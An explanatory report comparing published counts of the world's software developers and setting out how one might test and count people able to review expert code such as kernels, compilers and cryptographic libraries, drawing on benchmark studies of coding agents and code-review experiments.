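# How many software developers there are, and how many can review expert code

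## The two groups to be counted

Software developers write and change computer programs, and industry estimates put their number in the tens of millions. Far fewer people could find a serious fault in an operating-system kernel, a compiler or a cryptographic library, and nobody counts them directly.

No licence or job title identifies the people who can review expert code. They are unusually good at one step of software work, which is reading a proposed change to a program and deciding whether it is right.

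### How a change reaches a program

Developers usually keep a program's code in a repository, a shared store that holds the current version and a record of earlier changes. Someone who wants to fix a fault usually follows the steps described in GitHub's *About pull requests*, a help page from the largest site for hosting repositories. The author of the fix makes a branch, a separate copy to work in, and saves the edits there. The author then opens a pull request, a proposal to bring those edits into the main version. Automated checks run on the proposal, other people read it line by line and comment, and the author revises it. Once the reviews and required checks are in order, someone merges the pull request, which makes the change part of the program.

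Computers run automated checks without anyone's attention, and the most important ones here are tests. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with what the test's writer expected. According to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026), a single change may set off checks of layout, tests that existing functions still work, and tests that the program still works with the services around it.

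Code review takes a person's time. In a published account of its engineering practice, Google describes code review as someone other than the author reading a change, and it requires this for almost every change, however small. The author sends the change to one or more reviewers, who see exactly which lines differ from the current code. The reviewers comment and the author sends new versions until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me".

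Someone must also have the authority to accept the change. In an open-source project, where anyone may read the code and propose changes, that person is a maintainer. Large projects divide the job among several maintainers, as the Linux kernel does with its many subsystems. According to the kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*, most subsystem maintainers keep their own copy of the source and want proposed changes to fit that copy.

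The author of a pull request can be a person or a coding agent, which is an AI system that takes on a task, edits the necessary files and submits the whole change. Older tools only suggested the next line of code to a human programmer. An agent's pull requests can go through the same tests and review as a person's.

### What a reviewer adds to the tests

A test covers only the cases that somebody thought to write down. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from Django, a framework for building websites. Django's escape() function replaces characters that have a special meaning in a web page, such as the apostrophe, with harmless codes. The coding agent Trae was asked to change the format of those codes. It made the change in escape(), and every test passed, because the tests checked only that function's output.

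The change was still wrong because Trae did not update another function, urlize(), to match. This function turns web addresses in a text into links, after turning the codes back into ordinary characters. It still handles only the old codes, so an address that contains a new one becomes a bad link. The human developer who wrote the official fix had changed both functions.

The edited lines are correct, so a reviewer could not have caught this by checking them. The fault is in a function that the agent never touched, so the pull request doesn't show it. To find it, a reviewer has to ask what else in Django uses the output of escape(), then remember urlize() or search for it. Google expects developers to test their changes before review, according to a copy of its reviewer guide that Advinans keeps online. It still wants reviewers to think about edge cases (unusual inputs) and look for concurrency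 problems, which arise when several parts of a program run at once.

Gaps of this kind are common, at least in the tests that researchers use to grade coding agents. The example comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real tasks from open-source projects. Li and colleagues took the official fixes and made small edits that changed what the code does. In 77% of the tasks, at least one altered fix still passed every test. This figure doesn't measure how often agents make errors that the tests miss, so the team wrote extra tests aimed at the gaps and graded ten leading agents again. The agents' success rates fell by 4.2% to 9.0%.

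Stricter tests can catch more incorrect submissions, but they can also reject correct ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS project used stricter tests on the same 500 tasks and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submissions that had previously passed, about one in five. Before grading anything, the SWE-ABS researchers had found 53 tasks in which their new tests required some particular behaviour of the official fix, and they had to revise or remove those tests.

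*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) includes a small check of what tests of both kinds can settle, using 90 agent-written changes to Django. The tests had marked 60 as wrong and 30 as correct. AI agents then reviewed the changes under a set of written rules, three researchers checked 30 each, and one of the three made the final ruling. Eight of the "wrong" changes turned out to be correct. Seven of those had failed because a test required a detail, such as the name of a helper function, that the task had never specified. Three of the "correct" changes turned out to be wrong because each failed on an input that the official fix handles and no test includes. In total, 11 of the 90 verdicts changed. This is one project and one sample, so I would not apply that rate to other code. But the reason for the corrections seems more general, since somebody had to decide what the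 program was supposed to do, and that could not be settled by running the tests.

Maintainers also turn down changes that complete the task. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, paid four maintainers from three projects to judge 296 AI-written pull requests without telling them who or what had written each one. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have refused roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and others were merely badly written. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to comments, so we can infer little from the result about what current agents could do with feedback.

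In the same experiment, METR mixed in human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. (The figure of one half already allows for this.) Much of this disagreement with the earlier decisions is probably a matter of taste. A record of approvals and refusals is therefore weak evidence of skill, and a definition of an expert reviewer should be based on the faults a person can find.

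### Who counts as what

A *developer* here is anyone a given survey or platform counts as making software, so both the definition and the total vary by source. GitHub counts people who join its site, and its *What to expect for open source in 2026* reports about 36 million new developers in 2025. They cannot all have started software jobs that year. A *professional developer* is someone paid to develop software, which excludes students, hobbyists and people who only have an account.

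*Expert code* is code whose serious faults an ordinary competent developer would probably miss. The standard examples are:

- the kernel, which controls a computer's memory and hardware on behalf of every other program;
- the compiler, which translates what developers write into instructions that the machine can run;
- the database engine, which has to keep records consistent while many users change them at once;
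- the cryptographic library, which does the encryption for other programs.

Faults in such code are hard to find. A kernel may fail only when two processors touch the same piece of memory in a particular order, which might happen once in a billion runs. A compiler bug can turn a correct program into a faulty one, so the symptom appears in someone else's work. Cryptographic code can return the right answer for every input and still reveal the secret key through tiny differences in how long it takes to run. Whether code counts as expert depends more on the change than on the project. Kernels contain plenty of routine code, and an ordinary online shop may have a few dozen lines of payment logic that need an expert reviewer.

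An *expert reviewer* is a person who can find the serious faults in a change to expert code without relying on the author's explanation. The last condition excludes many people who review such code today. A reviewer who reads the explanation, finds it sensible and checks that the code matches it does useful work, but will miss whatever the author missed. Coding agents make this condition more important. Rahman, Alam and colleagues point out in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) that an agent's pull request can come with a polished description and agent-generated tests and still leave the reviewer unsure about edge cases and how the change fits the project.

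This kind of expertise is also specific to one area of software. Someone who can spot a timing leak in an encryption routine may be no help reviewing a compiler.

### Three abilities that headcounts blur

Writing code, judging routine code and judging expert code are different abilities, and a count of developers is direct evidence only of how many people can write code. The ability to judge routine code is probably the next most common. At Google, every engineer takes part in code review, and a teammate can confirm that an everyday change is correct and understandable.

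Besides a colleague's opinion, Google wants approval from an owner of that part of the code and from someone who has completed the company's training in the style of the programming language. One person often fills all the roles. Google says it keeps them separate for scale, since most engineers can do the general check and owners can save their time for deciding whether the change belongs in their part of the code. Counting owners as expert reviewers would measure team policy as much as skill, because each team decides how widely to hand out ownership.

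Reviewers' willingness to accept a change depends heavily on the kind of code. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 people with review experience how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation once its tests had passed. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for three of the eight kinds of change surveyed.

| Kind of change | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
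| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Concurrency | 12% | 11% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

Passing the tests is almost enough evidence to accept a cleanup change, but it is very little evidence for a concurrency or security change, whoever wrote it. The survey recorded willingness rather than ability. A reviewer who asks for an explanation of a security change knows that the tests are not enough, but may not be able to find the fault if the explanation is wrong. Rahman and colleagues also did not set out to sample developers in general. The answers therefore help to show where routine code ends, but not how many people are competent to review code beyond that point.

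I think most people who can judge expert code can also write it, but some people can do only one. A security auditor may find holes in a kernel that she could not have written, and a strong kernel programmer may read other people's code carelessly. A count based on what people have written, or on what they have broken into, will therefore include some people who can't review expert code well and miss some who can.

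### Why the difference matters now

Coding agents started more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. According to Help Net Security's *Open-source collaboration is growing worldwide and putting pressure on maintainers* (2026), GitHub acknowledges that in many projects the time needed for review has grown faster than the number of maintainers, and it now lets a project limit how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once.

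People who deploy AI systems still want a human to judge the result. Hora and Robbes, whose work Rahman and colleagues summarise, found rules on AI contributions in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, and 74% of those rules required human involvement. People who evaluate AI systems also rely on human judgement, as METR did when it hired maintainers.

Training a coding agent raises the same difficulty, because the company needs to know which of the agent's answers were right. If it relies on tests alone, it will reward Trae's half of the Django repair as much as the complete one. It can look for better judges of routine code among a large share of the world's developers, but it needs expert reviewers for a change to a kernel or an encryption routine, and there may not be enough of them even if the total number of developers is large.

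Estimating the number of developers and expert reviewers takes five steps. The first is to choose a total for developers and state whom it includes. The second is to set a test of reviewing ability strict enough to separate expert reviewers from everyone else. The third is to count three groups whose members might pass it: senior systems engineers, security auditors and top-rated competitive programmers. The fourth is to combine these counts into one range, allowing for overlap between the groups and for members who would fail the test. The fifth is to compare that range with the volume of code that AI systems now write.

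## Choosing an estimate of the total

Published totals for the world's developers range from about 21 million to more than 225 million. JetBrains' *Data Playground*, an online dashboard from a maker of programming tools, gives 20.8 million for 2025. Evans Data's *Global Developer Growth and AI Adoption*, an undated post from a market research firm, gives 27 million. SlashData's *Global Developer Population*, a web page from another research firm, gives 48.4 million. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), a yearly review of activity on its site, gives more than 225 million, according to the Japanese technology news site @IT.

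These organisations count different people, so the table puts their definitions next to their numbers.

| Source | Estimate | Date | Who counts as a developer | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBrains | 20.8 million | 2025 | People in paid programming, testing and data jobs | Official job statistics, scaled by population |
| Evans Data | about 27 million | undated | Probably professionals only | Statistical model combined with a survey |
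| SlashData, professionals | 36.5 million | early 2025 | The professionals among its 47.2 million developers at that date | Survey calibrated against outside counts |
| SlashData, everyone | 48.4 million | third quarter of 2025 | Anyone involved in software projects | The same |
| GitHub | over 225 million | October 2026 | Anyone with an account | Count of accounts |

GitHub's figure is about a year newer than the others. JetBrains' latest total is for 2025, though it has invited developers to take its 2026 survey. In *14 software developer trends & insights you need to know*, SlashData's marketing manager, Georgakopoulos (2026), still gave 48.4 million in March. The extra year explains little of the gap, because GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) already reported more than 180 million, almost nine times JetBrains' figure for the same year.

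### Density times population

JetBrains starts from job statistics that governments and international bodies publish. Countries classify jobs differently, so it picks the occupations in each country that come closest to programming. Its ten occupations for the United States include computer programmers, software developers and web developers, but also database administrators, software testers, data scientists, statisticians and operations research analysts, who use mathematics to solve planning problems such as scheduling. JetBrains leaves out students and hobbyists because it considers its data too limited to count them.

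JetBrains then divides the number of developers in a country by its population to get the developer density. Suppose a country's latest statistics show 200,000 developers among 50 million people, a density of 0.4%. If the density has been rising by 0.02 percentage points a year, JetBrains projects 0.42% for the following year. It multiplies this by the United Nations' estimate of the new population, say 51 million, and gets about 214,000 developers. If the official statistics are out of date, it leaves the density at 0.4% and gets 204,000.

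For countries that publish no usable statistics, JetBrains takes the average density of each country in the same region and uses the 10% quantile, the value that only about a tenth of them fall below. In a region of ten countries with densities of 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 1%, the missing country would get about 0.2%, although the regional average is 0.55%. This seems sensible, since a country without job statistics probably has a small software industry, but it will make the total too low if a country with a large industry lacks data.

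When JetBrains tested the model on past years, the true values differed from its forecasts by 14% on average. An error of that size in the estimate of 20.8 million gives a range of roughly 18 to 24 million. This range is only a rough guide, because some errors were larger than the average and, if the average is over countries, errors in opposite directions would partly cancel in the world total. The test also can't show whether the chosen occupations contain the right people, and it can't be run for countries that have no official figures.

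### Calibrating a survey

SlashData begins with a survey of more than 10,000 developers, which it had run 29 times by early 2025. SlashData's research director, Kostas Korakitis, explains in *There are 47.2 million developers in the world* (2025) that the firm combines the answers with the numbers of accounts on GitHub and on Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer site for programmers), and with employment statistics from the United States and the European Union.

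The following numbers are invented to illustrate a simple calibration. Official statistics show 1.7 million people in a country's software developer jobs, and one in five survey respondents there has such a job. The calibration therefore gives an estimate of about 8.5 million developers of all kinds. But if the survey reached too many hobbyists and the true share is one in four, the correct total is 6.8 million, so an error of five percentage points in the share makes the estimate 1.7 million too high.

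In practice, SlashData recruits respondents separately for each survey through dozens of channels, and it weights the answers to correct for channel, region and the kind of software people work on. But weighting can correct only for differences that the firm knows about and can measure. If people who enjoy answering surveys about programming also take part in more software projects than their colleagues, the weights may not remove the resulting bias.

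The firm counts as a developer anyone who takes part in software projects "in any capacity", as Korakitis put it when someone asked about visual tools. These tools let people assemble an application from ready-made parts with little or no programming, and SlashData estimates that their users grew from 5 million in 2022 to nearly 9 million in 2025. Someone who uses them to build a booking form for a dental practice can count as a developer, and so can a software project manager who writes no code. About 10.7 million of the 47.2 million developers in early 2025 were amateurs, a group that had shrunk by more than a million in a year.

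SlashData uses its survey to estimate how developers are spread around the world. It therefore doesn't need to assume that other regions resemble the United States or Europe, or to guess at missing countries as JetBrains does, but its estimate depends heavily on who answers in each region. The figures for China suggest that this can distort the estimate. SlashData put Greater China at 2.4 million developers in 2022 and 5.8 million in early 2025, while JetBrains put China at 3 million professionals in 2019 and 3.9 million in 2024. SlashData uses a broader definition and covers a slightly larger area, so its figures should be higher than JetBrains' in every year, yet its 2022 figure is below JetBrains' figure for 2019. Some of the growth in SlashData's figure between 2022 and 2025 is probably due to a change in whom the survey reached.

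### What happened to earlier estimates

JetBrains' 2023 method gave a world total of 13.4 million professional developers. A year later, JetBrains' *Global Developer Population Reaches 19.6 Million in 2024* used a new method and gave a total of 19.6 million, 46% higher. Most of the increase came from the change of method. When JetBrains recalculated earlier years with the new method, it got 18.2 million for 2023, only 1.4 million fewer than in 2024. Its new estimate for 2019 was 14.1 million, more than the old method had given years later.

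JetBrains attributes the change to newer labour statistics, a model that now allows for countries where the number of developers was growing faster, and the addition of software testers and data scientists. It could add these jobs once official statistics separated them from others in which many people do not write code. The company doesn't say how much each change contributed.

The 46% revision to JetBrains' total is more than three times the model's average error of 14%. The two figures are consistent because the 14% describes how well the model predicts official numbers under one set of definitions, while the revision changed the definitions and the data. An estimate of expert reviewers based on a fixed share of JetBrains' total would also have risen by 46%, even though the number of people able to review expert code had not changed.

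Evans Data's *Worldwide Professional Developer Population of 24 Million Projected to Grow* (2019) counted 23.9 million professionals and projected 28.7 million for 2024. The firm later published a figure of 27 million, which is 1.7 million below the projection. The post with that figure is undated, so the size of the miss is uncertain, but it includes a figure of 17 million developers who use AI in their work, so it can't be much older than 2024. Evans Data also expected India to have more developers than the United States by 2024. By JetBrains' count it did not, with 2.6 million professionals against 2.9 million in the United States.

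Outsiders can't easily find out what went wrong. Evans Data feeds published statistics into a computer model, which ranks variables by how well they predict the number of developers and produces a figure for each country. Its chief executive, Janel Garvin, said in 2019 that most of the variables for countries without statistics concerned technology and education. The model is private, and the full *Worldwide Developer Population Report* (2025), now in its 39th edition, is available only to subscribers. Evans Data has redacted the excerpts it shows to everyone else.

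SlashData's *Global Developer Population 2019 Community Edition* (2019) lets readers compare how the three firms' counts of professionals have changed from the same starting year.

| Source | Professionals in 2019 | Latest figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlashData | 13 million | 36.5 million | 2.8 times |
| JetBrains (revised series) | 14.1 million | 20.8 million | 1.5 times |
| Evans Data | 23.9 million | about 27 million | 1.1 times |

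SlashData's and JetBrains's estimates for 2019 are close, and Evans Data's is far higher. SlashData's estimate is now the highest, and Evans Data's is in the middle. The three firms' growth rates cannot all describe the same workforce. Part of SlashData's growth may come from people who joined software projects without becoming programmers, as the rise of visual tools would suggest, but the firm does not publish enough detail to separate them from programmers. This disagreement is a good reason to distrust any claim about the profession's growth rate that relies on one firm's series.

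### Four counts of one country

The United States is a useful test because it has detailed official statistics. The latest are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), a yearly report on the number of employees in each occupation. According to OfficeBlues, a website that republishes the bureau's data, there were 1,687,890 software developers in May 2025.

| Source | Count | Date | Who is in it |
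|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 1.69 million | May 2025 | Employees in the occupation "software developers" |
| JetBrains | 2.9 million | 2024 | People in ten occupations |
| SlashData | 9.5 million | early 2025 | Anyone involved in software projects, for all of North America |
| GitHub | 38.3 million | September 2026 | Account holders located in the United States |

The official count is lower than JetBrains' mainly because it covers a single occupation. The government counts testers, data scientists, web developers and the other jobs on JetBrains' list separately. The agency's survey of employers also leaves out the self-employed.

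Some of the difference may arise because JetBrains extends past trends. Its figure for the United States rose by 11% a year between 2019 and 2024. The official count of software developers rose by only 2% in the year to May 2025, from 1,654,440 a year earlier (a figure from *Software Developers salary*, another republished table). The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of 10% for developers and testers combined over the decade to 2035, or about 1% a year. If employment keeps growing that slowly, a model that extends the earlier trend will overestimate the number of developers.

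SlashData's 9.5 million is more than three times JetBrains' number. Including Canada explains little of the gap, because JetBrains ranks it below Brazil, which has about 0.6 million professionals. Including amateurs explains somewhat more. Worldwide, 77% of SlashData's developers are professionals, and the same share in North America would leave about 7.3 million. That is still more than twice JetBrains' count, so most of the gap must come from people who are paid. The most likely explanation is that SlashData's phrase "in any capacity" includes people from other occupations. SlashData's definition covers an electrical engineer who programs a factory controller and a designer on a software team, but neither has a job on JetBrains' list. Survey errors may also add to the gap.

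GitHub defines a developer as "Anyone with a GitHub account", and it takes each developer's country from the location they give. Its count therefore includes students who signed up for one course and managers who opened an account to read bug reports, and it can still include them after they stop using the site. GitHub notes that its users include scientists, designers and people who contribute something other than code.

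GitHub's 38.3 million American accounts amount to nearly one for every four employees in the country. In the official release, 6.4 million construction workers made up 4.1% of employment, which implies about 156 million employees in all. The number of American accounts grew by more than 10 million in a year, according to @IT, which is about six times the official number of software developers.

Dividing GitHub's figures by a constant would not give the number of professionals, because the ratio of accounts to professionals varies too much between countries. In 2025 there were nearly eight GitHub accounts in India for each professional that JetBrains counts. In Brazil there were about eleven, using JetBrains' figure for 2024.

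### Counts by language and activity

Kernels, database engines and cryptographic libraries are mostly written in C, C++ and, increasingly, Rust, so an estimate could start from the number of people who use those languages instead of the world total. SlashData estimates that C++ had 16.3 million users in 2025, up from 9.4 million in 2022, and that Rust had more than doubled to over 5 million. It attributes the growth of C++ to games, high-performance applications and embedded systems (the programs inside cars, appliances and industrial machines).

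These communities overlap a great deal because most developers use several languages. SlashData estimates about 23 million users each for Java and Python, and Georgakopoulos gives about 27 million for JavaScript. Adding the 16.3 million for C++ brings the sum to roughly 89 million, almost twice SlashData's number of developers. Many of those counted for C++ may have used it only briefly.

The estimated size of a language community depends on whether it includes everyone who used the language or only those who named it as a main language. JetBrains collected both figures for India. Of the country's 2.85 million professional developers, about 1.69 million had used JavaScript in the past twelve months, but only 862,000 named it among their three main languages. For SQL, the language of database queries, the figures were 1.35 million and 459,000. Counting only main languages therefore reduces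 the JavaScript total by about half and the SQL total by about two thirds.

GitHub measures language communities more narrowly, by the number of people who contribute code in a language each month. @IT reports GitHub's forecast for September 2027, which is about 13 million people a month for TypeScript (a variant of JavaScript), about the same for Python, 7.4 million for JavaScript, and no more than about 2.2 million for any other language. SlashData's figure of 16.3 million for C++ is therefore at least seven times GitHub's forecast for that language. Neither count is wrong, because plenty of C++ code is kept outside GitHub and many people who use C++ do not do so every month. But SlashData's figure would be a poor starting point for counting people who can review a kernel, since it includes students who have finished one C++ course and hobbyists who program model railways.

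JetBrains estimates the size of any smaller group by multiplying its share of survey answers by the number of developers. The dashboard uses this method to estimate that 1.92 million people in India do code review, about two thirds of the country's professionals. The same method could produce a world total for reviewers, but that total would include everyone who reviews any code at all. Most of that work is reading everyday changes, as at Google, where every engineer takes part. Survey answers about what people do can't be used to separate expert reviewers from colleagues who approve minor changes, such as a new button.

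### Which total suits which question

A total is useful when it counts the people the question is about. The number of GitHub accounts is the right measure of how many people could open a pull request on an open-source project tomorrow. SlashData's 48.4 million suits a company that sells tools to everyone who makes software, including amateurs and people who never write code. For the paid workforce across many countries, JetBrains' 20.8 million is the better choice. Within a single country, an official count is better still if it covers the relevant occupation.

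An estimate of expert reviewers should start from the number of professional developers. Learning to find a subtle fault in a kernel or an encryption routine takes years of work on such code, and most people who get those years are paid for them. Using GitHub's figure instead of JetBrains' adds about 200 million people to the total but probably very few expert reviewers. Exceptions such as unpaid maintainers, some academics, and students who excel at programming contests are few enough to add separately, without counting every account holder.

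Of the professional counts, JetBrains' is the easiest to check. It comes from official job statistics, the company publishes its formula and an average error, and the American part can be compared with a government figure. But it includes statisticians and may continue old trends for too long. SlashData's count of 36.5 million professionals, about 75% higher, can serve as a high alternative.

The choice between JetBrains' and SlashData's totals matters less than the share of developers assumed to be able to review expert code. If that share were one in a thousand, a figure invented for this example, JetBrains' total would give 20,800 expert reviewers and SlashData's 36,500, while GitHub's accounts would give 225,000. The two professional counts differ by less than a factor of two, but a guess at the share could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Counting likely groups of reviewers directly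 is therefore better, with the total kept as a check. For example, an estimate of two million expert reviewers would mean that about one in ten of the world's professional developers, by JetBrains' total, could find a serious fault in a kernel, a compiler or something equally hard.

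## Setting a test for who can review expert code

Counting expert reviewers directly requires a test of who qualifies. Job titles and records of approved changes are poor guides, so the test has to measure how well a person finds faults in code. The simplest method is to give a reviewer code with known faults and count how many of them the reviewer reports.

An examiner can plant faults in correct code and so control their number and kind, but planted faults may be easier to spot than accidental ones. Alternatively, the examiner can show reviewers code from before a project fixed a fault. Those faults are realistic, but reviewers who follow the project may remember them.

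### Detection, false alarms and the pass mark

The detection rate is the share of the known faults in the code that a reviewer finds. Someone who objected to every change would score 100%, so the test also needs some correct changes to measure the false-alarm rate. This is the share of correct changes in which the reviewer reports a serious fault.

When faults are rare, most of a reviewer's objections can be wrong even if her false-alarm rate sounds low. Suppose that 5 of every 100 changes contain a serious fault, and that a reviewer detects 80% of these faults and raises false alarms on 10% of correct changes. She finds four of the five faults but also objects to nine or ten of the 95 correct changes, so about 70% of her objections are wrong.

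The examiner also has to choose a pass mark, and the number of people who qualify depends heavily on it. In an invented example, 1,000 candidates each review code with ten faults. A hundred are strong, with an 80% chance of finding any given fault, 300 are average, with a 50% chance, and 600 are weak, with a 20% chance. The table gives the number who would pass on average, assuming that finding one fault doesn't affect the chance of finding another.

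| Faults needed to pass | Strong candidates who pass | Others who pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 99 | 207 | 306 |
| 7 of 10 | 88 | 52 | 140 |
| 9 of 10 | 38 | 3 | 41 |

Raising the pass mark from five to nine cuts the number who pass from 306 to 41, although nobody's ability has changed. At the low mark, two thirds of those who pass are not strong reviewers, while at the high mark 62 of the 100 strong reviewers fail through bad luck. A longer test reduces both errors. With 40 faults and a pass mark of 28, which is still 70%, about 98 people pass and 96 of them are strong.

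A reasonable standard for reviewing expert code is a detection rate of at least 70% and a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, on changes from the candidate's own area and without the author's explanation. The 70% is a judgement, and it assumes that a second person will also read risky changes. If two reviewers each miss 30% of the faults, and their misses are unrelated, 9% of the faults will get past both. If each misses 50%, 25% will. Real pairs will do worse, because a fault that is hard for one reviewer to find is usually hard for the other.

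A test with 40 faulty and 40 correct changes would take a candidate a working week at half an hour per change, so nobody is likely to give it to thousands of kernel and compiler engineers. The available evidence comes from much shorter experiments on ordinary business and web code.

### What unaided reviewers find

In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues published an experiment in which they hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three types:

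- cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser;
- cross-site request forgery, which tricks a user's browser into sending a request that the user never intended;
- SQL injection, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database query.

None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist, so some who seemed to be better reviewers may just have been more willing to report a problem.

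Edmundson's reviewers knew they were looking for security problems. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested what reviewers find when they haven't been told to look for such problems. It asked 146 volunteers, most of them working developers, to review a change to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. The volunteers thought the study was about code review in general.

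The researchers had planted one of two faults in the change and assigned the versions at random. Both faults came from failing to check user input. One version put the user's text straight into a database query, a textbook case of SQL injection. The other accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain something by entering a negative number, much as a request for minus five days off might add five days to an allowance. The code on the screen was enough to find either fault.

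After the review, the researchers told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, but not what it was. The volunteers who had missed it could then look again.

| Planted fault | Reviewers | Found it at first | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked number | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 (68%) |

Reviewers were about three times as likely to find the SQL injection as the unchecked number. Braz and colleagues describe the injection as seven times more likely to be found, but their figure is a ratio of odds. The odds are the number of people who found a fault divided by the number who missed it, or 52/28 for the injection and 14/52 for the unchecked number.

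The two faults have the same cause and similar remedies, so the most likely reason for the gap is that developers have seen SQL injection many times. Volunteers who found it often called it common and easy to notice. Most serious faults in a kernel or a database engine are probably more like the unchecked number, because they follow no familiar pattern and the reviewer has to work out what could go wrong.

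A year later, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of telling reviewers what to look for. The 150 volunteers reviewed 160 lines of Java that register users on a website. This time every volunteer had the same two faults to find. If saving a new user failed, the program wrote the user's private details to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

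The researchers randomly divided the volunteers into four groups. They gave the first group no special instructions and told the other three to look for security problems. Two of those three also got a checklist. One group's was a general list of 22 items, and the other's had seven items tailored to this code change.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log leak | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
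| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a fitted checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

One sentence of instruction made a very large difference, and the checklists added no statistically significant benefit. Both checklists had items that pointed to the two faults, yet about half of the people given a checklist still missed the log leak.

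Of the 117 volunteers who were told to look for security problems, 84 (72%) found at least one fault and 43 (37%) found both. Of the 33 who had no such instructions, eight (24%) found one fault and nobody found both. The share of ordinary developers who "can review" this change therefore ranges from zero to 72%, depending on the pass mark and the instructions.

All three experiments predate ChatGPT, so they measure people without AI review tools. Later studies test whether people review code differently when they think an AI system wrote it. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), 28 students had to check and repair faulty code from Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The students who knew where the code came from did better. They also used search tools to trace the code more often, about 4.6 times versus 2.8 for the others, although this difference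 could be due to chance.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to separate the effect of labelling code as AI-written from that of the code itself. The researchers took code that people had written before October 2021, planted faults in it, and marked some passages as the work of an invented AI tool called Code-ForgeAI. According to the title, reviewers spent more time on the marked passages but scrutinized them no more closely. Since people had written all the code, the experiment can't show whether faults in AI-written code are harder to find.

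A larger experiment suggests that the complexity of code affects reviewers' decisions more than being told who wrote it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiment, in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision. Telling them that a person or an AI system had written it had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. A test for expert reviewers could therefore probably use faults in human-written code, as long as that code is as complex as the code they will review.

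### What predicts detection

Years of experience predicted detection poorly in all three security experiments, although employers often judge developers by them. Edmundson and colleagues concluded that a more experienced reviewer is not necessarily more accurate. Braz's team used regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while allowing for the others, and found no significant effect of years as a professional developer in either of its experiments.

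Experience may still matter. In the 2022 experiment, its estimated effect on finding the log leak was close to zero, but the margin of error was wide. Each step up the experience scale could have multiplied the odds of finding the leak by anything from about 0.7 to 1.4. Four steps separate a year or less from 11 years or more, so the total effect could be large in either direction. It is safer to conclude that years of general programming are too weak a sign to use as a pass mark.

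Frequent practice at reviewing may matter more. In 2021, each step up a scale of how often people had reviewed code in the past year multiplied their odds of finding the fault by about 2.6, but the 2022 experiment showed no such effect. The evidence is somewhat better for the habit of thinking about vulnerabilities while writing code. This habit predicted detection in 2021, and in 2022 it helped with the log leak but not with MD5.

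Volunteers who had taken security courses were more likely to find the SQL injection in 2021, but courses had no significant effect once the regression controlled for other factors. Training may help people recognise faults that a course has shown them but do little to help them find others.

The volunteers' own explanations suggest that knowledge of the particular fault matters. Only one of the 33 people without security instructions found the log leak in 2022, and that person worked at a bank that warns its staff about sensitive data in logs. Those who missed MD5 without instructions most often said they lacked knowledge or experience. Instructions to look for a problem can't help reviewers who don't recognise it, as with one volunteer who had a checklist, considered MD5 and decided it was a good choice.

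Even so, instructions had the largest effect of anything the researchers varied in 2022. Many developers have knowledge they don't use unless prompted. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked roughly 180 developers what they look for in code review, and only nine mentioned security. When they were then asked about security, 111 said they always consider it. Some reviewers also assume security is someone else's job. A volunteer who missed MD5 expected "some separate security assessment" to deal with it.

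Candidates should therefore know before they start that some changes contain serious faults, because the test is meant to measure what they can find. In everyday work, they will find a smaller share of these faults whenever they are reading for something else, such as clarity or style.

The test needs several kinds of fault, because a person who is good at spotting wrong results may be no better than average at spotting security holes. In the 2021 experiment, the researchers had added an ordinary bug that appeared only with an unusual input, and 76 of the 146 volunteers found it. Those volunteers were not significantly more likely than the others to find the vulnerability.

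None of these experiments shows how much it helps to know the particular program. Braz's team wrote new code for both of its experiments so that nobody would have an advantage. Familiarity probably matters a great deal when the fault lies outside the changed lines, as in the Django example, so a maintainer might pass the test on her own project but fail it on someone else's.

### Experienced engineers who missed faults

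People who check the coding questions used to test AI systems do something close to code review. They read the problem description, the official fix and the tests, and decide whether the three agree. OpenAI has twice stopped trusting a set of coding tasks after examining it more closely.

The first was SWE-bench Verified, the set of tasks in which Li and colleagues found gaps in the tests. It came from a larger collection called SWE-bench, which researchers had built in 2023 from problems that 12 open-source Python projects had already fixed. Some of the larger collection's tests rejected correct solutions or failed because of the computer's set-up, and some task descriptions were too vague to have one right answer. In 2024, OpenAI asked experienced software engineers to examine 1,699 of the tasks and remove the bad ones. Three engineers judged each task independently, and 500 tasks made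 it into the new set.

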